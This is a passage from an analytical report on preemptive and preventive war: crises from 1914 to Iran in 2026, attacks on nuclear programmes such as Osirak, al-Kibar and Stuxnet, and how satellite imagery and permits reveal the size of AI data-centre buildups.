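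Israel's advantage from striking first is easier to establish than Egypt's intentions. American intelligence expected Israel to win no matter who attacked first, so Israel may not have needed a first strike to survive. But Israeli aircraft could do far more damage while Egypt's were parked in the open, and more Israelis would have died in a war that began with an Egyptian raid.

### Israel in 1973

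In the autumn of 1973, Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal, saying they were there for an exercise. Syria reinforced its positions opposite the Golan Heights. Israel saw both buildups, and in late September King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria was ready for war.

In 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. It therefore took the Egyptian preparations for an exercise and the Syrian ones for a precaution against an Israeli attack. Both inferences were plausible, since Egypt had held large exercises before and Syria had lost a dozen aircraft to Israeli fighters in September. Israel had also gone on an expensive alert that spring for a war that did not come, which made officials more reluctant to raise the alarm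 again.

In the early hours of 6 October, a highly placed Egyptian source told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. When Meir met her advisers at about 8 a.m., they expected war by evening. David Elazar, the chief of staff, asked to mobilise the reserves fully and to launch an air strike on Syria that afternoon. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, opposed the strike and wanted a smaller mobilisation. Meir approved a call-up of more than 100,000 reservists but rejected the strike.

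Her main reason was that Israel might need American help and would be less likely to get it if it looked like the aggressor. American officials had previously warned Israel not to strike first. She had already decided when the US ambassador visited later that morning, and she assured him that Israel would not attack first. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m., several hours earlier than she expected, and quickly overran parts of Israel's front lines. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

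The United States began a large airlift of weapons to Israel eight days later and eventually delivered about 22,000 tons. Meir believed this justified her decision not to strike first, but Washington also wanted to match Soviet deliveries to Egypt and Syria and might have helped Israel anyway.

It is also unclear how much a first strike would have achieved. Egypt had built concrete shelters for its aircraft after 1967, and both Arab armies had strong anti-aircraft missile defences. Elazar did not propose striking the Egyptian infantry waiting to cross the canal. Meir's choice was also easier than it would have been before the 1967 war, because Israel now held the land it had captured in that war and could lose ground without immediately endangering its cities.

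Israel is still the clearest example of a government that expected an attack within hours, had the option of striking first and decided against it. It probably gave up some military advantage, but it kept a supplier it could not easily replace.

### Japan in 1941

In July 1940, soon after Germany defeated France, the US Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 per cent. The figures were public, so Japanese planners could work out how long they had before their fleet fell far behind. They expected it to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944.

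The expansion gave Japan a reason to fight early if it fought at all. The question of whether to fight became urgent when Japan occupied southern Indochina in July 1941 and the United States cut off its oil, leaving it with perhaps two years' supply. Japan could withdraw from Indochina and negotiate over its war in China, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Naval leaders thought the United States would probably resist a seizure, so they planned to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor at the same time.

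Bad winter weather and the arrival of American reinforcements in the Philippines also gave Japan reasons not to wait beyond December. Japan's attack on 7 December was preventive. The new American ships it feared were still years from completion, so Japan could not destroy them. It hoped to win enough territory that the United States would accept a settlement before the ships arrived.

American leaders saw an advantage in letting Japan move first. In late November, Secretary of War Henry Stimson recorded in his diary that President Roosevelt wanted Japan to fire the first shot "without allowing too much danger to ourselves". Jervis and colleagues cite the entry as an example of governments trying to avoid blame on the eve of war. It does not show that Roosevelt expected an attack on Pearl Harbor; his advisers were mainly watching Southeast Asia. The raid sank or damaged eight battleships but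 also ended most American opposition to entering the war.

### Cuba in 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers expected some of the missiles to be ready to fire within days or weeks. Few thought the Soviet Union was about to launch them. But the missiles would bring more American cities within range, and accepting them would make Kennedy look weak, so the case for a strike was mainly preventive.

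Kennedy at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. His advisers also considered an invasion, a naval blockade and a diplomatic approach to Moscow. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, even in a surprise attack, and any that survived might be fired at the United States. Warning the Soviet Union before an attack would avoid some of the blame but would let it hide the missiles or make threats of its own.

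Several advisers, including Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise raid to Pearl Harbor. *Historical Trends on Preemption* explains that surprise makes starting a war look worse because countries at peace expect to stay at peace until one of them announces otherwise, so a surprise attack is deceitful as well as violent. This concern made an open blockade more attractive than a raid, even though a raid might have done more damage.

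Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October and kept the air strike in reserve. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. American officials learned years later that the island had also held short-range nuclear weapons, so an invasion following an air strike could have been far more dangerous than they had realised.

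### Ukraine in 2021 and 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, withdrew some of them, then began a larger buildup in the autumn. Anyone could follow the buildup in commercial satellite images and videos of military trains. By 18 February 2022, the United States estimated the force at 169,000 to 190,000 personnel, including Russian-backed fighters in eastern Ukraine. President Biden said that day he was convinced President Putin had decided to invade.

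Ukrainian leaders had seen the same troops but were less sure that Russia would invade. Russia said the troops were there for exercises, and it had used earlier deployments to apply pressure. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that constant talk of war was causing panic and damaging the economy. His government called up reservists only in the last days before the invasion, and declared general mobilisation on the day it began.

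Even if Ukraine's government had been certain of an invasion, it would have had little reason to strike first. Ukraine had few missiles that could reach the Russian assembly areas and could not have crippled a force of that size. It also depended on Western weapons and money. The US government was publicly warning that Russia might stage an attack on its own side as a pretext for invading, and a Ukrainian raid would have given Russia a real pretext. Shortly before the invasion, Ukraine instead moved its aircraft and air defences, which reduced what Russia could gain by surprise.

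*Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that when defence has the advantage, the weaker side does better to wait for the attack. Ukraine's defence of Kyiv fits this advice, although Ukrainian leaders seem to have waited for reasons other than certainty that they could hold the city.

### Iran in 2026

Israel and the United States had bombed Iran in June 2025, and President Trump was threatening to bomb it again if it rebuilt its nuclear or missile programmes. On 6 January 2026 Iran's Defence Council, which was set up after the June war, declared that Iran would take "objective signs of threat" into account rather than limit itself to responding after an attack. The translation is from Israel National News' *Iran threatens preemptive strike if it detects imminent security threat*.

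The statement did not specify which signs would be enough. *Why "preemptive war" on Iran's agenda against Israel?* (2026), published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, interpreted it as allowing a preemptive attack and suggested that recent American and Israeli remarks already counted as an objective threat. Under that interpretation, Iran could have claimed a right to attack before seeing any troops or aircraft move.

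Israel was similarly suspicious of Iran. In December, its officials had reportedly warned Washington that an Iranian missile exercise could be preparation for an attack. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg's *Иран заплаши Израел с възможни превантивни удари* (2026) relayed media reports that Prime Minister Netanyahu had also tried to reassure Tehran, telling it through Moscow that Israel did not want to escalate. On the day of the council's statement, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, wrote that the enemy was a liar and that Iran did not believe it.

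The United States then built up its forces near Iran, and on 28 February it and Israel attacked. Iran had not struck first, despite its warning, most likely because a first strike would have achieved too little. Iranian missiles could damage bases and ships, but they could not stop American and Israeli aircraft from hitting back, and missile defences would have reduced the damage. Netanyahu had publicly promised a severe response. Iran also faced growing protests at home in January.

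Waiting also left Iran some hope of avoiding war. Trump had said that he would attack if Iran rebuilt its programmes, and that he hoped it would not. Iranian leaders who believed him might have expected to prevent an attack by holding back or reaching a deal. Attacking first would have ended that hope and made it easier for the United States to justify the war.

Iranian officials later spoke more openly about preemption. *Iran could take ‘pre-emptive’ action under new ‘offensive’ doctrine* (2026), from the state broadcaster PressTV, reports an army spokesman's claim in August that Iran's doctrine had changed from defensive to offensive. According to the analyst Azizi in *Iran’s Emerging “Offensive Doctrine” is Becoming Clearer*, the same spokesman called Iran's 17 July attack on an American base in Jordan a preemptive operation. Since Iran and the United States had already fought that year,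 the attack may have been closer to what RAND calls operational preemption, forestalling the enemy within an existing conflict.

Azizi thinks Iran was trying to deter attacks at an earlier stage by making it dangerous even to prepare for one. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that additional American forces sent to the region could become targets. The threat might discourage another buildup, but it could also persuade the United States to strike as soon as its forces arrived, or to attack from farther away with less visible preparation.

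### Imminence, advantage and blame

The table compares what each government could reasonably have believed before it decided. The ratings are judgements, and some would differ if historians had not known the outcome.

| Government | Was an attack on it imminent? | Expected advantage of going first | Political cost of going first | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Unclear, but Russia was mobilising | High under its own war plan | High, because it meant invading Belgium | Attacked |
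| Israel, 1967 | Possible but disputed | Very high | Moderate, and lower after weeks of diplomacy | Attacked |
| Israel, 1973 | Almost certain in the last hours | Moderate | Very high | Waited |
| Japan, 1941 | No | High but temporary | High, though Japan underrated it | Attacked |
| United States, 1962 | Unlikely | Uncertain, because some missiles might survive | High | Blockaded Cuba |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Yes, though its leaders had doubts | Low | Very high | Waited |
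| Iran, 2026 | Likely | Low | High | Waited |

In these seven crises, the expected advantage of going first distinguishes the governments that attacked from those that waited better than the imminence of an enemy attack does. Israel was surer of an attack in 1973, when it waited, than in 1967, when it attacked, and Japan struck without facing an attack at all. Germany, Israel in 1967 and Japan all thought that surprise or speed would let them do something that would soon become much harder. The other four either doubted that a strike would do enough or could manage without one.

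Blame for starting a war mattered most to governments that needed outside help. Israel in 1973 and Ukraine in 2022 relied on foreign weapons, so being blamed could have weakened them militarily. Germany's leaders also cared about blame, but not enough to give up the invasion of Belgium. Japan had no comparable patron to lose and seriously misjudged how Americans would react.

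## When have states attacked a rival's weapons programme, and did it work?

A state that has not yet built a nuclear bomb cannot launch a nuclear attack, so a strike on its nuclear programme is usually preventive. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks by states since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way. Governments also discussed or planned other attacks but did not carry them out.

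### The Soviet Union after 1945

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons until the Soviet test of August 1949, and some Americans wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the atomic bomb project, said in September 1945 that the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow rejected international control of atomic weapons. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly urged the country to become "the first aggressor for peace". President Truman rebuked him and had the air force remove a general who told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

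The United States could not have carried out such an attack on the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. According to RAND, it had nine atomic bombs in July 1946 and 50 two years later. In December 1946 only 30 of its bombers could carry them, and many Soviet targets were too far away for the crews to fly home. A study presented to Truman in January 1950 estimated that 70 to 85 per cent of the bombers would reach their targets and that their bombs would destroy between half and two-thirds of the industry nearby. On these estimates, the attack would destroy about 35 to 57 per cent of the targeted industry. A study from May 1949 found that the planned offensive would neither make the Soviet government surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

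Few people knew about these weaknesses, which limited their part in the debate. Even Truman had no formal briefing on the number of bombs until April 1947, and the figure shocked him. The main obstacle was moral, according to both RAND and *Historical Trends on Preemption*. In a 1954 poll, 75 per cent of Americans rejected attacking the Soviet Union while the United States still had the advantage in nuclear weapons. Officials also had no plan for governing a defeated Soviet Union, and European allies feared being caught between the two sides. *Historical Trends on Preemption* adds that the diplomat George Kennan thought Stalin much less reckless than Hitler, which weakened the case for fighting early.

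It is hard to tell how much the moral objection mattered, since officials had good reason to cite principles in public. A shortage of bombs can't be the whole explanation, because President Eisenhower also rejected preventive war in January 1955, when the United States had well over a thousand. By then the Soviet Union had its own bombs, and a study finished the next month found that even a very large American attack could not be relied on to destroy them.

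### China in 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy expected a nuclear-armed China to become America's main adversary by the late 1960s. In July 1963 he asked Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and there is no record that Harriman mentioned a strike.

American officials kept working on the idea, and at one point considered using saboteurs from Taiwan. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that conventional bombing was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons. A State Department paper of April 1964 pointed out that the United States might not have found all the production plants, so even a successful raid might not stop China from making a bomb within a few years.

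That September Henry Rowan, a Defense Department official, argued that bombing two key installations would set China back two to five years and might deter it from rebuilding. Robert Johnson, who wrote the State Department paper, replied that a single attack would not be enough. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone but wanted to ask Moscow again about acting together. The Soviet ambassador gave the impression that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one three weeks later, on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium device, but it used enriched uranium, which suggests the doubts about the target list were justified.

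RAND concludes that the lack of Soviet cooperation was probably the greatest obstacle to attacking China's nuclear programme, because a joint attack would have done much less political damage. Fuhrmann gives more weight to the expected military consequences. Officials would have had to accept serious risks to delay the programme by a few years. In RAND's account, Kennedy's fears were exaggerated, because China built only a limited nuclear force and did not use it to coerce its neighbours.

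### Soviet hints in 1969

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. Soviet specialists had helped set up the Chinese programme, so Moscow probably knew better where to aim than Washington had in 1964.

But China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and may have had a few usable weapons by then. Its enormous army could also have drawn the Soviet Union into a long war. The United States did not encourage an attack, and the two communist governments reopened border talks that autumn. Fuhrmann believes that Moscow seriously considered a strike. Moscow may also have hinted at one to frighten China into negotiating, in which case it got much of what it wanted without attacking.

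### Yongbyon in 1994

North Korea's known plutonium production depended on a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, both visible to American satellites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, found irregularities there and asked for special inspections. North Korea responded in 1993 by announcing it would leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs.

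The US defense secretary, William Perry, had a plan to destroy North Korea's nuclear plants from the air and thought it would work. He later said the administration had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the nuclear programme. But North Korea had thousands of guns facing the South, many within range of Seoul. American commanders estimated that a war could kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days, along with a great many civilians.

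Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and returned with an offer to freeze the programme. Under an agreement signed that October, North Korea stopped producing plutonium at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, longer than the delay Rowan had hoped to gain by bombing China. But North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

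### Osirak in 1981

Israel was worried about Iraq's Osirak reactor, and in 1977 it approached Iran about joint strikes on Iraqi nuclear facilities. Iran was not interested then, but it bombed the reactor within days of Iraq's invasion of Iran in September 1980, causing only minor damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

The Osirak reactor was an unusually good target. It was the centrepiece of the Iraqi programme, France had supplied it, and its location was well known. Israel attacked before the reactor had begun operating, so there was little danger of spreading radioactive material. Iraq was already fighting Iran and could do little to retaliate.

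Iraq never rebuilt the Osirak reactor, but it did pursue nuclear weapons after the raid. Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. She found that Iraqi scientists had until then been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, with little direction from Saddam Hussein. French technicians and IAEA inspectors would also have made it difficult to use Osirak for weapons unnoticed.

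Within months of the raid, Saddam released a leading physicist from detention to work on enriching uranium, which Iraq could do in buildings easier to hide than a reactor. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that by 1991 Iraq was nearly able to make nuclear weapons. American aircraft bombed many of its nuclear sites in the Gulf War that year but missed others, partly because the United States did not know they existed.

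Defenders of the raid say it bought time. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said Saddam would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs". Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war and inspections that followed ended its programme. History News Network's *Calculating The Risk Of Preventive War* calls the attack "undoubtedly wise" but gives no evidence. Braut-Hegghammer herself accepts that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and technically harder route.

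Both sides could be right about different periods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the raid Iraq would have had a 10 per cent chance of getting a bomb within five years and a 25 per cent chance within twelve. If the raid cut the five-year chance to 2 per cent but raised the twelve-year chance to 60 per cent, it made Israel safer at first but put it in more danger later. The delay might still have been valuable if something else stopped Iraq within the twelve years. That happened after Saddam invaded Kuwait, but Israel could not have counted on it in 1981.

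There is better evidence that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor enlarged the country's secret weapons programme than that it delayed a bomb. Iraqi records and witnesses can show what Saddam ordered after the attack, whereas Begin's claim of a delay depends on what Iraq would have done with a reactor under foreign supervision. The war with Iran might have made Saddam expand the programme anyway, so the raid may not explain all of its growth. RAND concludes that ending a nuclear threat for good usually requires replacing the government behind the programme, which normally takes an invasion.

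### Syria in 2007

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy for the American air force but refused. He later wrote that an attack without warning or an announced justification would create "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it started operating.

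The blowback Bush feared did not come, and few leaders condemned Israel. Syria denied having a reactor and bulldozed the ruins. Israel kept quiet for years, apparently so that the Syrian president could avoid retaliating without admitting what he had lost. Syria had missiles that could reach Israeli cities, so this silence may have been as important as Syria's military weakness in preventing retaliation.

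There is no public evidence that Syria built another reactor, which makes al-Kibar the best example of a strike that worked. But the civil war that began in 2011 would probably have prevented rebuilding anyway. Rebels and then Islamic State overran that part of the country, so the raid may also have kept them from capturing a working reactor. Syria depended heavily on North Korean help and seems to have had far fewer scientists than Iraq used after 1981.

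### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2009 and 2010. Researchers and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted responsibility. It is the best-known cyberattack to have broken machinery in a weapons-related programme.

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which separates the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The rotor turns about a thousand times a second, so a change of speed can wreck it. The computers that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz were not connected to the internet, and Stuxnet probably reached them on a contractor's equipment or a removable drive. It acted only on a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. When it found that arrangement, it briefly drove the rotors about a third faster than normal and, weeks later, slowed them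 almost to a stop. It hid the changes from the operators, who could easily have blamed the failures on bad parts.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of Natanz's nearly 9,000 centrifuges. Some American officials claimed that Stuxnet had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. That estimate seems too high, because Iran replaced the broken machines within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The attack may still have slowed Iran's expansion.

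Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 and published analyses of how it worked, after which Iran could look for and remove it. Like other clandestine capabilities, it lost most of its value once exposed. The need for secrecy also limited the damage it could do, since breaking every centrifuge at once would have made the sabotage obvious.

Stuxnet did not lead to immediate war. Iran had no wreckage to show the world and at first could not be sure it had been attacked. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks, which may have been retaliation.

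### Iran since June 2025

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. A leaked preliminary American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon put it at one to two years in July 2025.

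These estimates depend more on what happened to Iran's enriched uranium than on the state of the buildings. The IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, according to the agency's public report of September 2026, cited in Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Bombs usually need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60. By the agency's standard, about 42 kilograms at 60 per cent could yield one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. Iran has not said what became of the stock. Satellite images show vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored some of it, but not what they carried.

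Iran may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. It declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

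The attacks also caused most inspections to stop. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for safety reasons, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation days later. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, according to a Persian text of the agency's November 2026 report published by Tabnak.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further strikes on nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have been unable to assess the damage on the ground because Iran has let them into only the Bushehr power station, which the attacks did not damage. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. The agency said in November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material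 in peaceful use. This is not a finding that Iran had diverted any of it.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. Iran defends its refusal by citing its security and an American offer of rewards for information about its programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). These reasons are a convenient excuse if Iran is hiding uranium, but they have some basis. Two states have bombed Iran's nuclear sites twice, and an inspector's report on what survived would help them choose targets for a third attack. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is especially severe for a country that expects more bombing.

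The strikes succeeded against the plants but left the attackers knowing less about the uranium. Before June 2025, inspectors could measure the stock, so a decision to make a bomb would have been hard to hide for long. Iran would now need centrifuges and a working site to enrich the uranium further. This is a serious obstacle, but Iran may be able to prepare them unseen. That possibility makes it harder for Iran to prove that it is not building a bomb and gives its enemies more reason to attack on suspicion. The second attack, in 2026, does not prove that the first one failed, because its aims also included Iran's missiles and navy.

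### Which programmes do states attack?

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They compared these statistically with cases in which states did neither. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider it if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the state with the programme was highly autocratic, and if the two had different foreign policy interests. They conclude that states attack when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of a particular country getting the bomb.

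Fox and colleagues (2020) reran Fuhrmann and Kreps' analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of about 1.006. This rules out a calculation error but adds no new cases. Many of the attacks also took place during wars, when states bomb each other's power stations and factories too. Iraq's raids on the Iranian reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, for instance, were part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets.

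Fuhrmann notes that every state attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although several democracies considered building the bomb or built it. He thinks people trust democracies more because legislatures and courts restrain their leaders. But Britain, France and Australia were also American allies, so those alliances might have protected them whatever their form of government. India was a democracy but not an ally of Pakistan, and Pakistani officials considered attacking its nuclear sites in 1984.

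In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported that neither likely retaliation nor international condemnation deters states from attacking. This is hard to reconcile with the individual cases. Fear of a Korean war weighed heavily when the United States considered striking North Korea in 1994. In the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann's later chapter reports that India held back partly because it expected condemnation.

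The most likely explanation is that the data combine attacks with serious plans to attack. If the plan to attack Yongbyon counts the same as the attack on Osirak, the comparison can show what makes governments consider an attack but not what makes them abandon one. A strong fear of a rival's bomb may lead a government to consider an attack seriously, even when the retaliation it expects stops it from going ahead.

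### What an attacker needs

The programmes attacked at Osirak and al-Kibar each depended on one main site. In both cases, the attacker knew where the site was, the target state would need years to replace it, and that state either could not retaliate effectively or had a reason not to. The table applies these conditions to the other cases. The ratings are judgements about what attackers could have known at the time.

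| Target and possible attacker | Few sites? | Known locations? | Slow to rebuild? | Limited retaliation? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, late 1940s (US) | No | Poorly | Unclear | No | Spared |
| China, 1963–64 (US) | Apparently | Partly | Two to five years at best | Uncertain | Spared |
| China, 1969 (Soviet Union) | No | Mostly | Unclear | No | Spared |
| North Korea, 1994 (US) | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Spared |
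| Iraq, 1981 (Israel) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a reactor | Yes | Bombed |
| Syria, 2007 (Israel) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Bombed |
| Iran, about 2009–10 (probably US and Israel) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the attack stayed secret | Sabotaged |
| Iran, June 2025 (Israel and US) | No | Mostly | Disputed | Partly | Bombed |

Every programme that escaped attack lacked at least one of these conditions, though not always the same one. At Yongbyon, the only serious obstacle was North Korea's ability to retaliate against Seoul. In 1964, American officials worried less about Chinese retaliation than about plants they had not found and how little time a raid would gain. The Soviet Union of the late 1940s was a poor target on nearly every count, because it was too big and too little known to disarm, and its army could have invaded Western Europe in response.

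The number of sites matters because a programme may survive if the attack fails at any one of them. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each site, it has only a 53 per cent chance of destroying all the sites in a programme with six. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the target has a seventh site that the attacker doesn't know about, the chance of destroying every site falls to about 43 per cent. These figures assume that the target needs only one surviving site, which understates the attacker's chances if each plant does a different job.

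The June 2025 strikes on Iran show that these conditions can change. Iran's programme was spread over several sites, some deep underground, and it could retaliate with missiles. But the United States had bombs designed to reach buried targets. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences the year before and had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese ally that Iran had counted on to retaliate. Both attackers also seem to have accepted that they might only delay the programme.

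Governments that were unsure of success often looked for a partner. The United States wanted Soviet help against China in 1964, the Soviet Union sounded out Washington in 1969, and India hoped to attack Kahuta with Israel. None of them went ahead alone. Israel also asked for American help in 2007, but it attacked al-Kibar alone after Bush refused. The target was a single undefended building within range of Israeli aircraft.

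## What can a rival see of an AI buildup?

The Israeli pilots who bombed Osirak and al-Kibar knew exactly where their targets were. A government worried about a rival's largest AI projects could probably find most of them too, because big data centres are easy to see from space. It would have much more trouble working out what the people and machines inside had achieved.

### Buildings, cooling and paperwork

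A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so a large one needs a lot of cooling equipment outdoors. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, tracks these sites by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid, according to its *Methodology*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that a warehouse can be just as big, but has lorries and loading bays around its edges instead.

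Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse but frequent, so anyone can see when builders clear the land for a data centre and put up its walls. Commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less show the individual cooling fans.

Companies also disclose their plans in permit applications and public announcements. In the United States, they normally need an air-quality permit for a data center's generators, and the applications often give the owner, address and number of buildings. Companies announce many projects long before they finish them. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 publicly announced campuses since early 2021 that would each need over 100 megawatts. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), the sites Epoch follows take from just over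 a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A rival therefore usually has at least a year's notice of new capacity.

### Estimating a site's power

Epoch usually starts with the cooling, because the amount of heat a site can remove limits how much power its chips can use. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They estimated from the specifications of similar equipment that the towers could remove about 210 megawatts of heat, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit. They then subtract an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies to get the *IT power*, the capacity available to the computing equipment.

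If a company discloses its chips, Epoch can use those instead. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to a stock-market filing, the first cluster there has about 110,000 Nvidia processors using about 210 megawatts. Epoch adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which gives 239 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records that an image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to support about 200 megawatts.

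Analysts estimate how much computing a site can do by dividing its power by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need. They often have to guess the type of chip from what the owner has been buying.

Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so if it estimates 1,000 megawatts, the true figure would usually be between about 710 and 1,400. Larger mistakes are possible. When Epoch's analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model gave 1,500 megawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Company announcements are not a safe substitute, because the Federation of American Scientists found that they did not match satellite images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates.

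Epoch AI now lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15,700 megawatts. The table shows the five largest and, for comparison, a Huawei site in China. Compute is in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance.

| Site and chip owner | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
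| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 |

The ranking of the largest AI data centers changes within weeks. Colossus 2 was first in September 2026 with about 946 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle ahead on 6 November, before a further expansion put Colossus 2 back ahead. Trackers also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1,000 megawatts, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

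### How well do outsiders know Chinese sites?

Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are American, so its coverage of China is probably less complete.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their count for SemiAnalysis is more than 1,000 facilities with over 24,000 megawatts, including sites that do no AI work. SemiAnalysis sells this data, so it has an interest in making other estimates look poor. But its explanation for the differing estimates is plausible, because ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the capacity, is privately owned and rents nearly all of its space.

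Outsiders can learn a lot by watching one site for a long time, as they have with Huawei's Horinger data center. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so it probably does not contain powerful AI chips. They inferred that buildings in the other two zones were running because they saw water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured blurs on the fans, which showed that the fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also cites cars parked outside one building and a local government notice that another was complete.

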